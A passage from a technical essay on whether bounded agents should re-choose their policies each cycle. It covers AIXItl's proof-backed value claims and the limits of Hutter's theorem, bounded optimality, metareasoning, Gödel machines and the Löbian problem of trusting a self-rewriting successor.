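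A set of choices is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if, after every history, no player could gain by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists under mild conditions, but there may be more. On the path with growing rewards, an agent with a two-step horizon has two equilibria. In one, it would leave at any odd-numbered step, so it collects ½ at the first. In the other, it would leave at any even-numbered step, so it collects ⅔ at the second. Either is better than never leaving, but Lattimore and Hutter regard the difficulty of choosing between equilibria as one more reason to give an agent time-consistent preferences.

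A bounded agent with a constant goal is in a much better position, because all the players want the same thing and the first has no reason to bind later ones. In the ten-cycle example, it should be willing to give up to 3.6 in reward to keep the freedom to choose again. The naive assumption is also a safer error for the bounded agent, which expects $M(h)$ and on average receives $W(h)$, which is at least as much. The agent on the path always expects a reward that it never collects.

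But an agent that underestimates its own future can miss opportunities to learn. Add a safe action to the ten-cycle example that pays 0.7 in either environment and reveals nothing, and put "always play safe" in the class. The first column of numbers gives the value of keeping to one policy for all ten cycles. The second gives the value if the agent ranks the policies once more after the first cycle:

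| First action | Keeps to one policy | Ranks again after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 | 7 |
| $a$ | 6 | 9.6 |
| $b$ | 4 | 9.4 |

An agent that re-selects its policy uses the first column and plays safe. It learns nothing from the reward of 0.7, so it does the same in every later cycle and ends with 7, the same as an agent that chooses in advance. An agent that used the second column would play $a$, giving up 0.1 in expected reward in the first cycle to find out which environment it is in.

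Chang also describes a procedure that uses the second column, called parallel rollout. The agent considers every possible action. For each one, it looks at the situations that might follow and assumes that it will then switch to the best policy for that situation. In terms of rewards, it performs

$$\arg\max_y\;\mathbb E\big[\,r+M(hyx)\,\big]$$

Like policy switching, this procedure is never worse than any policy in the set, but it also takes its next re-selection into account. It ignores later re-selections.

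If the agent took all of them into account, working backwards from the last cycle, it would replace $M$ in this formula with the value of its own later choices. As long as some policy in the class takes each action after each history, the result is Bellman's equation for the unlimited class. The agent would then act as well as the best unlimited policy, but it would need all the computation that policy requires.

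## How does AIXItl choose again in every cycle, and what does that guarantee?

The proof that choosing again never does worse in expectation requires exact values, which no program can compute under the universal mixture. AIXItl therefore ranks programs by lower bounds on their values, which the programs supply themselves. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as every program it can choose from when they are compared by these bounds, but he doesn't prove that it earns at least as much reward.

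### Claims in place of values

In cycle $k$, a program $p$ outputs an action and a number $w^p(h_{<k})$, its claim about its future reward. A program could print a huge claim every time, so Hutter admits only programs whose claims are *valid*:

$$w^p(h)\le V^p_\xi(h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

The condition covers every possible history, including those that $p$ would never have produced. Nobody can check it by computing the value and comparing it with what $p$ claims, so AIXItl requires a formal proof, at most $l_P$ bits long, that the claims of $p$ are valid.

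A valid claim can be far too low. A program that always claims 0 is valid as long as rewards are never negative. Katayama (2018) points out in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that AIXItl needs this assumption, while AIXI doesn't. A program can also use 0 as a fallback. In each cycle it tries to prove that a higher claim is not excessive, and it claims 0 if it fails. Such a program is easy to prove valid in advance, because its structure rules out an excessive claim.

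To see how high valid claims can get, Hutter considers an endless calculation that approaches the value of the best policy from below. A program that stops this calculation after $i$ steps has a lower bound to claim and an action to go with it. The bound is on the value of the *best* policy, so strictly speaking the program may claim it only if it also carries out the plan behind it. As $i$ grows, the claims approach the highest possible value after every history. Some histories need a much larger $i$ than others, but AIXItl can follow a different program in each cycle, so no single $i$ has to suit them all.

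Proofs also help with slow environments. The shortest environment programs have the most weight in the mixture, and some of them take an extremely long time to run. If a policy's program can prove that a short, slow environment always behaves like a longer but faster one, it can use the fast one to support a high claim without running the slow one.

### The algorithm

Hutter lists nine steps, which come down to six. AIXItl carries out three of them before the first cycle:

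1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof that some program's claims are valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Attach a timer to each program that remains. If it hasn't finished within $t$ steps in some cycle, its claim for that cycle is 0 and its action is arbitrary.

It repeats the other three in every cycle:

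4. Give every program the latest action and percept, and run it for up to $t$ steps.
5. Perform the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Under Hutter's "best vote", unlike a weighted majority, one program with a well-supported claim can overrule a million others.

The proofs don't depend on the history, so AIXItl searches for them once and repeats only the ranking in every cycle. Much of its work is done before it starts, so it is only partly a case of re-selection.

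Every program keeps running in its own memory, even if AIXItl has never followed it, so a program that takes over in cycle 1,000 already has its intermediate results from the first 999. This removes one of the obstacles to switching between bounded policies, but AIXItl needs enough memory to hold up to $2^{l+1}$ programs at once.

### Continuing a history that other programs produced

By cycle 30, the history may contain actions chosen by several programs, and perhaps no single program would have chosen them all. AIXItl still ranks every program from the current history onward, as re-selection does.

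If program length were unlimited, AIXItl could ignore programs that would have acted differently in the past, because for each of them some other program repeats the recorded actions up to now and then behaves as the ignored program would. Such a program may not fit within $l$ bits. If the agent has two possible actions, storing 29 past ones can take 29 bits, which is most of a 40-bit program. An agent that ignored every program inconsistent with its past actions would soon have few left to choose from.

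A program that was inferior at the start can also become the best one, and in AIXItl this can happen without its claim increasing. Hutter leaves the denominator out of the value formula, so the claims are bounds on future reward multiplied by the total weight of the environments that still fit the history.

In the example with eight environments, a program that has only the rule for environment 7 can claim at most $99/8=12.375$ at the start, and a program with the rules for environments 1 and 2 can claim at most 24.75. If the first percept then reveals environment 7, only an eighth of the weight is left. The first program can still claim 12.375, but the most the second can claim drops to 0.

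### What the theorem guarantees

The main result is Theorem 14 in Hutter's paper. It compares AIXItl with any program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, uses at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$ bits. According to the theorem, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. By definition this means

$$w^{\text{AIXI}tl}(h)\ge w^p(h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

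AIXItl's own claim is the highest claim among its programs. The theorem follows immediately, because the highest claim is at least as high as every other.

The theorem also gives AIXItl's running time and program length. The set-up takes time of the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$, since there are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check and each check takes about $l_P^2$ steps. Each cycle takes time of the order of $2^l\cdot t$. The program for AIXItl is short, because it needs little more than the three numbers $l$, $t$ and $l_P$.

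Suppose each program has at most 20 bits and runs for at most a million steps per cycle. AIXItl then takes roughly $10^{12}$ steps per cycle. A proof about a program has to include the program, so the limit on proof length, $l_P$, must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. If 200 bits were enough for the proofs, the set-up would take about $6\times10^{64}$ steps, as many as $6\times10^{52}$ cycles.

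Hutter uses the example of a secret message to illustrate what the set-up could achieve in theory. The message is encrypted with the product of two large primes, and the agent needs those primes to read it. AIXI can find them because the theory ignores its computing time. AIXItl could find them in a long enough set-up, and decryption would then be easy, but no practical set-up is that long.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes the factor $2^l$ as too large for a direct implementation but reducible in various ways. It also presents an algorithm that solves every well-defined problem as fast as the fastest method for that problem, up to a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and lower-order additive terms. In the 2003 paper, Hutter calls that algorithm a theoretical way around the factor $2^l$, but still thinks that removing the factor without losing generality will almost certainly be very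 difficult.

The theorem doesn't cover the reward that AIXItl actually earns. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the agent simply as superior to any other within the same limits. The 2003 abstract calls it "effectively more intelligent", which is closer to the theorem, but the paper also says that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within the limits, apart from the extra computing time. That doesn't follow, because a higher claim is evidence of a better policy only if the claim is valid, and the theorem doesn't show that AIXItl's own claims are valid.

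### Entering and leaving

Here is a case in which they are not. An agent lives for two cycles in an environment that it knows. In cycle 1 it can stay out of a building, which pays 2 immediately and nothing later, or enter, which pays nothing yet. If it has entered, it can go on in cycle 2 and receive 5, or leave and receive 0.5. AIXItl has three programs to choose from:

| Program | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2, after entering | Total reward on its own |
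|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Enter, claim 5 | Go on, claim 0 | 5 |
| $q$ | Stay out, claim 2 | Leave, claim 0 | 2 |
| $s$ | Enter, claim 0.5 | Leave, claim 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every claim in the table is valid. In cycle 2, $p$ would earn 5, but a claim of 0 is allowed because it doesn't exceed 5.

AIXItl enters, because the claim of 5 is the highest. In cycle 2 the highest claim is program $s$'s 0.5, so AIXItl leaves and ends with a total of 0.5. It would have earned 5 by following $p$ throughout and 2 by following $q$. The theorem still holds, because AIXItl's claims of 5 and 0.5 are the highest in their cycles. But its claim in cycle 1 is ten times what it then earns, so AIXItl would fail the test it applies to its own programs.

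In an example this simple, a short program could enter, go on, and claim 5 both times. AIXItl would follow that program if it were available, so the example assumes that the limits exclude it. This assumption is more plausible in a larger environment. Suppose entering leads to one of a thousand rooms, and a general theorem shows that going on gives an average reward of 5, but working out the reward in a particular room takes more than $t$ steps. A program can then prove a claim of 5 before it enters but has to claim 0 once it is inside.

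### A condition on successive claims

To see what went wrong in general, let $C(h)$ be the highest claim after history $h$, with $C=0$ after the last cycle. The expected total reward of AIXItl is

$$W(\epsilon)=C(\epsilon)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[\,r_k+C(h_{<k+1})-C(h_{<k})\,\big]$$

This is true whatever the claims are, because they cancel from one cycle to the next and leave only the rewards. The agent earns at least its initial claim if no term in the sum is negative. In the example, the term for cycle 1 is $0+0.5-5=-4.5$, because the highest claim fell from 5 to 0.5 and the agent received no reward.

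The designer can prevent this by imposing a stricter condition on each program. If $p$ outputs action $y$ after history $h$, its claim must satisfy

$$w^p(h)\le\mathbb E\big[\,r+w^p(hyx)\,\big]$$

A program's claim must not exceed its expected next reward plus its own next claim. Suppose every program meets this condition and AIXItl follows $p$ after $h$. Then

$$C(h)=w^p(h)\le\mathbb E\big[\,r+w^p(hyx)\,\big]\le\mathbb E\big[\,r+C(hyx)\,\big]$$

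so no term in the sum is negative. The same argument works from any later history, which means that AIXItl's own claims are now valid too. For claims without the denominator, the condition has the same form, except that the right-hand side adds up $\xi(hyx)\,r+w^p(hyx)$ over the possible percepts, where $\xi(hyx)$ is the weight of the environments that still fit.

In the example, if $p$ repeats its claim of 5 in cycle 2, AIXItl goes on and earns 5. If $p$ instead lowers its first claim to 0, AIXItl follows $q$ and earns 2. The condition also makes the original test unnecessary. Every claim is 0 after the last cycle, and working backwards from there shows that no claim can exceed the program's value. Exact values meet the condition with equality, so the never-worse result follows again.

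The new guarantee still depends on the claims. AIXItl earns at least the highest claim at the start, and a program worth 5 that can prove nothing about itself does not raise that minimum. The condition can even lower the agent's reward. Suppose $p$ still claims 5 and then 0, but some program not in the table always claims 5 after entering and goes on. AIXItl would earn 5 without the condition. The condition forces $p$ to lower its first claim to 0, so the agent stays out and earns 2 unless another program can justify entering.

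In a known, deterministic environment, AIXItl could just remember that $p$ claimed 5 and keep to $p$ until a rival claims more than that. In other environments this can fail, because the 5 may be an average of very different outcomes. Suppose $p$ is worth 9 after one percept and 1 after another, each with probability ½, and $p$ again claims 0 in cycle 2. After the good percept, a rival claims 6, so AIXItl switches and earns 6 instead of 9. After the bad percept, a rival claims only 4, so AIXItl keeps to $p$ and earns 1. AIXItl therefore averages 3.5, although $p$ on its own would have averaged 5.

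Research on POMDPs uses a condition closely related to this one. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls a value estimate $V$ *uniformly improvable* if $V\le TV$, where $TV$ is the estimate obtained by looking one step ahead, choosing the best action, and using $V$ for everything after that. Repeating the calculation then raises the estimate steadily towards the true value. But AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim, and that program's action need not be the best action in $TV$. Uniform improvability therefore protects an agent that looks one step ahead, but not necessarily AIXItl.

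*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) requires its initial lower bound to be both valid and uniformly improvable. It gets such a bound by assuming that the agent repeats one action forever and is always in the worst state for that action. If the worst reward is 1 and each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $1/(1-0.95)=20$. Even with the worst reward, the next reward plus the discounted next bound is $1+0.95\times20=20$, so the sum never falls below the current bound.

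Valid bounds without this property can still be useful if they are tight. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers a controller that looks ahead using either a lower or an upper bound on the best value. If the two bounds are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart, the controller loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(2-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ this is $21\varepsilon$. AIXItl has no comparable guarantee, because it has only lower bounds.

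### Good programs that AIXItl passes over

Hutter concedes that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions. A chess program might learn from millions of games to recognise strong positions and play very well, yet be unable to prove that it will win even once. AIXItl would choose a mediocre player with a modest but proven claim over it. A program's claims may also be valid but have no proof, or only proofs longer than $l_P$ bits.

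He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without somehow justifying them. That seems right for a program that compares the consequences of its moves. But he adds that the program might not be able to turn this justification into a useful estimate of value within a reasonable time, and AIXItl can use only the estimate.

Another limitation he describes is that some strategies can be finished only by the program that started them. A program may steer the environment towards situations in which it is especially good, and these are usually hard for another program to take over. In chess, a program might give up its queen for an attack that wins ten moves later. If it runs out of time to justify its claim halfway through the attack, AIXItl may hand the position to a program that has no instructions for the attack and plays on without a queen.

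The difficulty can also keep a weak player in charge. A better player may be able to claim only a low value from the positions the weak one has reached, so AIXItl doesn't switch until the game is over. Hutter therefore expects one program to displace another only between loosely connected episodes, such as separate games. He sees no problem if the episodes are independent, and perhaps none if their connections are weak enough.

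If the values were exact, neither case would count against re-selection. The agent would switch players mid-game only if the new player did at least as well from that position, and it would be right to keep the weak player if that were the best one available there. The lost attack has the same structure as the enter-and-leave example, with more moves. It is hard to say how often such losses would occur, because Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

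### Later variants

The name AIXItl is now used for two different agents. Hutter's construction applies the limits $l$ and $t$ to the policies, while the mixture still contains every environment. Many later descriptions limit the environment programs instead, including the 2022 survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* and a page on the online forum LessWrong. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that Hutter considers both kinds of limit. But he discusses an agent with limited environments only as a first attempt, and drops it because it can match only agents that search by brute force.

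Katayama also describes AIXItl as limiting the environment programs. His own agent, Unlimited Computable AI or UCAI, accepts environments of any length. To make this computable he has to deal with three difficulties:

- Environment programs can run forever. UCAI allows only programs in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. This excludes the environment from the halting example, which runs an arbitrary program to its end within one cycle.
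- There are infinitely many environments. UCAI works out values digit by digit, and the environments it has not yet reached have too little weight to affect the digits it has. It uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, because an ordinary binary digit might still change through carrying.
- An exact tie would make the comparison of two actions go on forever. UCAI lowers the weight of each environment by a tiny random amount, for instance by less than one part in $2^{64}$, so that accidental ties have probability zero.

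Katayama proves that a program can compute the action values to any precision, and that with the random adjustment it can find the best action with probability 1. An agent with a deadline can choose at random among the actions still tied for best at the last digit it computed.

This is an advance on agents that limit the length of their environments, but it doesn't show that UCAI is more powerful than the AIXItl of the theorem, whose policies can make claims based on the full mixture. UCAI also has no limited class of policies. It recalculates the best action in each cycle, but with a constant lifetime this only carries out the plan that was best at the start. The proof also doesn't limit how long a cycle may take. Katayama acknowledges that the agent has to simulate the environment many times per cycle, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that UCAI has the same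 problem with computing time as AIXItl.

More recent agents do not use proven claims. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reflective AIXI, which uses an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. At least one such oracle is limit computable, so reflective AIXI can be approximated by a randomised algorithm that can give an answer at any time and improves as it runs. The paper also describes Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead.

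Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce AIQI, an agent that learns to predict the value of its actions without a model of the environment. They prove that it eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible behaviour, provided that its prior gives some weight to the truth. AIXItl has no such guarantee about reward, but AIQI's guarantee applies in the long run and sets no limit on computing time.

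The textbook by Hutter and colleagues covers two methods for building agents that can run in practice. Context tree weighting efficiently updates a mixture of simple prediction models, and Monte Carlo tree search estimates an action's value by sampling possible futures. Monte Carlo tree search needs no proofs, but its estimates can be too high as well as too low.

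## Can a program fixed in advance do its own rethinking?

An agent that chooses its policy again in every cycle is also running a program. Its designer wrote that program before the first cycle, and it determines an action for every history, so it is itself a policy. A critic can therefore object that choosing in advance and choosing again are not alternatives, because the designer always fixes a program in advance and only has to decide whether that program should rethink.

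I think this objection is correct. It also shows that the comparisons so far have been unfair, because they limited the policies but set no limit on the chooser's length or time.

### The same budget for both

Suppose a program $R$ carries out re-selection over $\Pi_{l,t}$. It is $l_R$ bits long and takes $t_R$ steps per cycle, both larger than $l$ and $t$. Write $V^*_{l,t}$ again for the highest value at the start among policies within limits $l$ and $t$. Then

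$$V^*_{l,t}\;\le\;V^R_\xi(\epsilon)\;\le\;V^*_{l_R,t_R}$$

The first inequality is the earlier result that choosing again never does worse in expectation, so it holds only under that result's conditions. The second holds unconditionally because $R$ belongs to the larger class $\Pi_{l_R,t_R}$, so the best policy in that class is at least as good as $R$.

For AIXItl, $t_R$ is about $2^l\cdot t$, or roughly $10^{12}$ steps per cycle in the earlier case of 20-bit programs. A fair comparison is therefore with the best fixed program that has the same number of steps per cycle, the same memory and the same set-up time before the first cycle. The fixed program must also be allowed more than 20 bits, because AIXItl's own program contains a proof checker. The best such program earns at least as much reward as AIXItl.

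In the example with eight environments, the chooser needed all eight rules, and a fixed policy that can store all eight does as well as re-selection. Re-selection's whole advantage over the best 40-bit policy therefore came from the 120 bits that the calculation left out.

Some machines have a small fast memory and a large slow one. The best program for such a machine might keep the eight rules in slow memory and load whichever one it needs. One 20-bit rule would replace another in fast memory, as under re-selection, but the same program would be running throughout.

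The same argument applies to larger machines. An agent that re-selects from the larger class $\Pi_{l_R,t_R}$ could do at least as well as the best fixed policy in that class, but it would need a still bigger machine, and the best fixed program for that machine would do at least as well as the agent. Re-selecting can therefore beat choosing in advance only when the re-selecting agent has more resources.

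### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built this way of counting into their definition of a good agent. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine $M$ and the set $\mathcal L_M$ of all programs it can run. Let $V(p,M,\mathbf E)$ be the expected utility of running program $p$ on $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf E$ with known probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

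$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal L_M}V(p,M,\mathbf E)$$

In Hutter's setting, the environment waits for the agent to finish its cycle. Here, the environment carries on while the agent computes, and a program that hasn't decided yet performs no action. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first. The definition includes this loss because it measures what happens when the program runs. This holds whether the program spends its time choosing actions, choosing policies or rewriting itself.

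A bounded-optimal program always exists, since a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best one for chess.

They do find the best program for a much simpler machine, which sorts letters. The machine has several procedures for reading a postcode, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. The next letter arrives at an uncertain time, and the machine must then act on the best reading it has finished for the current one, or reject it if it has none.

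Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs them in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7, while the third never finishes in time. The expected quality is

$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$$

The third procedure alone gives $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. The second alone also gives 0.25, so in this small example a sequence has no advantage over the best single procedure.

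In the main simulation, the machine can choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that takes $t$ seconds reads correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both approaches do best, the best sequence of networks beats the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The sequence gives a quick first reading, so the machine rejects fewer letters when the next one comes early. The advantage grows as arrival times become less predictable.

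Forty networks allow about $10^{12}$ sequences in order of increasing quality, but the designer doesn't have to try them all. To extend a sequence, she needs to know only its last network and its finishing time, so she can fill in a table of the best value for each pair of network and time. This takes on the order of 1.3 million steps. Finding the best program is easy here because this class of programs has much more structure than programs in general.

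### Almost as good on a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V_n(p,M)$ be the lowest value of program $p$ on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times faster. A program $p$ meets the standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

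$$V_n(p,kM)\ge V_n(p',M)\qquad\text{for every program } p' \text{ and all } n>n_0$$

$p$ needs only a constant increase in speed to do as well as any rival in the worst case, once the environments are complex enough.

This makes it possible to write one universal program for deadlines that the designer doesn't know. The program first runs whatever would be best if it had 1 unit of time, then whatever would be best with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. Suppose a program written for the actual deadline finishes its answer at time $T$. The universal program's first run of length at least $T$ is shorter than $2T$, and all the runs through that one take less than twice its length in total. So the universal program has an equally good answer before $4T$, or before $T$ on a machine four times as fast.

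With the three postcode procedures, the universal program runs nothing, then the first procedure twice, then the third. On the faster machine it has a reading of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine has nothing until 2 seconds have passed and never gets beyond 0.5. (If the deadline comes without warning, the universal program also needs to be told when an answer is good enough.)

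Handling an unknown deadline thus requires a machine 4 times as fast. Running every program to find the best one requires a machine about $2^l$ times as fast, or about a million times for 20-bit programs. For a fixed $l$ this is also a constant, so an exhaustive chooser could meet the asymptotic standard too if evaluating a policy took only a constant factor longer than running it. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met the standard unless $k$ were enormous, but for the exhaustive chooser $k$ would be enormous.

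### Can a single action be rational?

If optimality is a property of programs, it's unclear what it would mean for a bounded agent to choose the right action in a particular situation. King's post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* (2025) argues that it means nothing. By Bellman's principle, following the best policy is equivalent to choosing the best action in every state if the agent is unbounded. This equivalence fails for a bounded agent, because there may be no program that always chooses the best action, and the best action may depend on how much computing the agent has already done. If computing produces heat, for instance, an agent might do better to think less on a very hot day.

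The post's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The agent sees 512 scrambled bits and has to guess how often the digit "e" occurs in the original when it is written in base 16. Since 512 bits make 128 base-16 digits, the expected number is 8, not the 32 (512 divided by 16) that the post mistakenly suggests as the natural guess. The string that King generated contains 10.

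So the best answer to this input is 10, but the best program almost certainly doesn't give it. It can't unscramble the input in time, and it can store the answers to only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. It probably gives the same default guess almost every time. King leaves the proof as an exercise.

A commenter pointed out that the example isn't well defined, because different inputs to SHA-3 can produce the same output and some outputs may have no 512-bit original. Choosing the first original in alphabetical order wouldn't help much, because an agent that found one wouldn't know whether an earlier one existed. The argument works as intended with the suggested repair, which replaces SHA-3 with a random permutation. The permutation pairs every output with exactly one input, and the agent can look up outputs from inputs but not the reverse.

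Exact re-selection would pick "always say 10" after this input, but only if the chooser had already reversed the permutation. The hard computation happens outside the policy, as in the environment Ghugare and colleagues built. Once we count that computation, no feasible program does what the chooser does.

King's conclusion seems to me slightly too strong. We can still criticise a single action by comparing the program with another that fits the same machine and differs only in what it does after that history. If the second program does better there, the first has made an avoidable mistake. An agent that always guesses 8 has made no such mistake if adding an exception for King's string would make its program exceed the length limit.

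### Deciding whether to think further

A program that rethinks also needs a way to decide when to stop. Eric Horvitz, who used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, worked on algorithms that can stop at any time and give better answers the longer they run. An agent using such an algorithm has to weigh a better answer against the delay. Reasoning about one's own reasoning in this way is called metareasoning.

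The standard rule comes from Russell and Eric Wefald's work of 1991. As Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe it, the agent always has a default action $\alpha$, the one that currently looks best. A computation is worth something only if it might replace $\alpha$ with a better action. Let $u_i$ be the agent's estimate of the utility of action $i$ after the computation. The net value of a computation that takes time $T$ is

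$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i u_i\big]-\mathbb E\big[u_\alpha\big]-\text{cost of delay}(T)$$

The agent performs the computation with the highest net value, and repeats this until no computation has a positive one. Then it performs $\alpha$.

Schut and Wooldridge illustrate the rule with a chief executive who can run a simulation before deciding whether to close factories. To put numbers on it, suppose that cutting spending is worth 50, and that closing factories is worth either 80 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 45. Cutting spending is the default. A simulation takes a week, shows which of the two figures is right, and costs 5 in delay. Its net value is

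$$\left(\tfrac12\times80+\tfrac12\times50\right)-50-5=10$$

so the executive should run it. A second, more detailed simulation couldn't change the decision, so its net value would be −5.

A computation's value is harder to calculate when the computation only helps with later ones. The value then depends on everything the agent might compute afterwards, and there are far too many possibilities to examine. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the problem by having the agent consider only one step of computation at a time and value each step as if it were going to act immediately afterwards.

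This can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the simulation has two parts that take a week each, and neither part reveals anything without the other. Together they are worth $15-10=5$, but the first part alone is worth −5, so an agent that looks one step ahead never starts. The agent that always played safe in an earlier example made a similar mistake by ignoring what it could do with the information later.

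Estimating the net value of a computation is itself a computation and takes time. If the agent applies the rule to every computation, including these estimates, it never acts. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best deliberation for a single decision is often harder than making the decision.

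Their way out is to evaluate the whole program over all the decisions it will face. Suppose that in half of the executive's decisions a simulation is worth 10, as above, and that in the other half it can't change anything and is worth −5. Simulating every time is worth 2.5 per decision on average. A quick check could show in advance which kind of decision it is. If the check costs $c$, then checking every time and simulating only when it helps is worth

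$$\tfrac12\times10-c=5-c$$

If $c$ is less than 2.5, this is better than always simulating. The designer can work that out once and write "always check first" into the program. The agent doesn't have to justify the check each time, so the regress ends. Chess programs do something similar when they use a fixed rule to decide how far to look ahead.

A program that does its own rethinking therefore needs at least one rule that it applies without first considering whether to apply it. The program may be able to replace that rule later, but only by using rules it already has.

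### A program that can rewrite all of itself

AIXItl never changes the proof search and ranking procedure it uses to choose, however slow they are. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program with no such fixed part. It begins with an ordinary procedure for acting and another that searches for proofs. It also contains a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its goal and any assumptions about the environment.

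The proof search looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that running it would be an improvement. The statement it has to prove is

$$u(\text{switch at time }t_1)\;>\;u(\text{do not switch at time }t_1)$$

where $u$ is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, after any costs of computing. When the machine finds such a proof and still has time to act on it before $t_1$, it runs the new code, which may overwrite anything in the program, including the proof search.

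The right-hand side of the inequality includes the possibility that a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and finds a better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for anything the current search would find. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. He adds that the proof also covers any further rewrites the new code will make, so the machine needs no separate level of reasoning about its reasoning.

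He suggests using AIXItl as the initial procedure for acting. Suppose a Gödel machine that starts this way is in an environment where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. AIXItl would begin with its enormous set-up, during which it earns nothing. The machine could find a short proof that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever, because set-up time reduces $u$, even though it doesn't affect the theorem about AIXItl.

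The initial proof search gives each method of finding proofs a weight and divides its time among the methods in proportion. A method with a weight of 1/1,000 that needs a million steps will succeed after roughly a billion steps. This slowdown is a constant factor, though possibly a huge one, and the machine can reduce it later only if it proves that some change to the search would help.

The Gödel machine is "globally optimal" only in a limited sense. The theorem compares making a rewrite with continuing the search. It doesn't compare the machine with other programs of the same size and speed, or guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber says that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, and that for some environments and goals it can never prove any improvement useful. The machine is also still a program fixed in advance. Its initial code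 determines which rewrites it will make after each history, so the best fixed program with the same resources does at least as well.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

To keep rethinking, a Gödel machine has to approve a successor that will also act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show why this is difficult. Their agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. The difficulty arises when the alternative is to replace itself with a new version of the same design.

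From outside, the replacement looks safe. The new version either takes its default action or has a proof that another action is no worse. But to approve the replacement, the old version must show that the new version's proofs can be relied on. If $T$ is the formal theory in which the old version reasons and $T'$ the one used by the new version, $T$ has to prove

$$\text{if } T' \text{ proves } \varphi,\text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

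for every relevant statement $\varphi$. Take $\varphi$ to be "0 = 1". The line then states that $T'$ never proves a contradiction. If $T$ and $T'$ are the same theory, $T$ has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. Löb's theorem, a related result from 1955, is more specific. If $T$ proves the line for a particular $\varphi$, then it already proves $\varphi$ itself, whatever $\varphi$ is. So an ordinary consistent theory can't approve even an unchanged copy of the agent by this argument.

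Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse. Suppose an agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

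They discuss two partial solutions. First, the agent can begin with a strong theory and give each successor a slightly weaker one that the stronger theory can prove sound. If it starts seven levels up, it can rewrite itself seven times. Second, the agent can use an infinite series of theories in which each proves the next sound, but only for statements of a restricted form, such as "at no time does the agent do $X$", where a computer can check each moment separately. This permits any number of rewrites and also covers comparisons of discounted reward if the rewards are computable. In 2014 they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

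Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face a further difficulty, because the machine must prove that switching to new code is strictly better than staying as it is. It can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best policy. The lever example avoids this difficulty because the unchanged machine loses reward while it waits and can never make up for it. The new code in that example also needs no further proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust any. The difficulty therefore mainly affects successors that would go on rethinking.

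AIXItl avoids part of the problem by never replacing its proof checker. But the problem comes up again with programs that search for proofs of their own claims and claim 0 if they find none. AIXItl has to prove in advance that such a program never claims too much, which means relying on the proofs the program will find. The general argument for relying on them works if the program uses a weaker theory than AIXItl does. Otherwise, AIXItl would have to check separately every proof the program has time to find.

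### The best bits to start with

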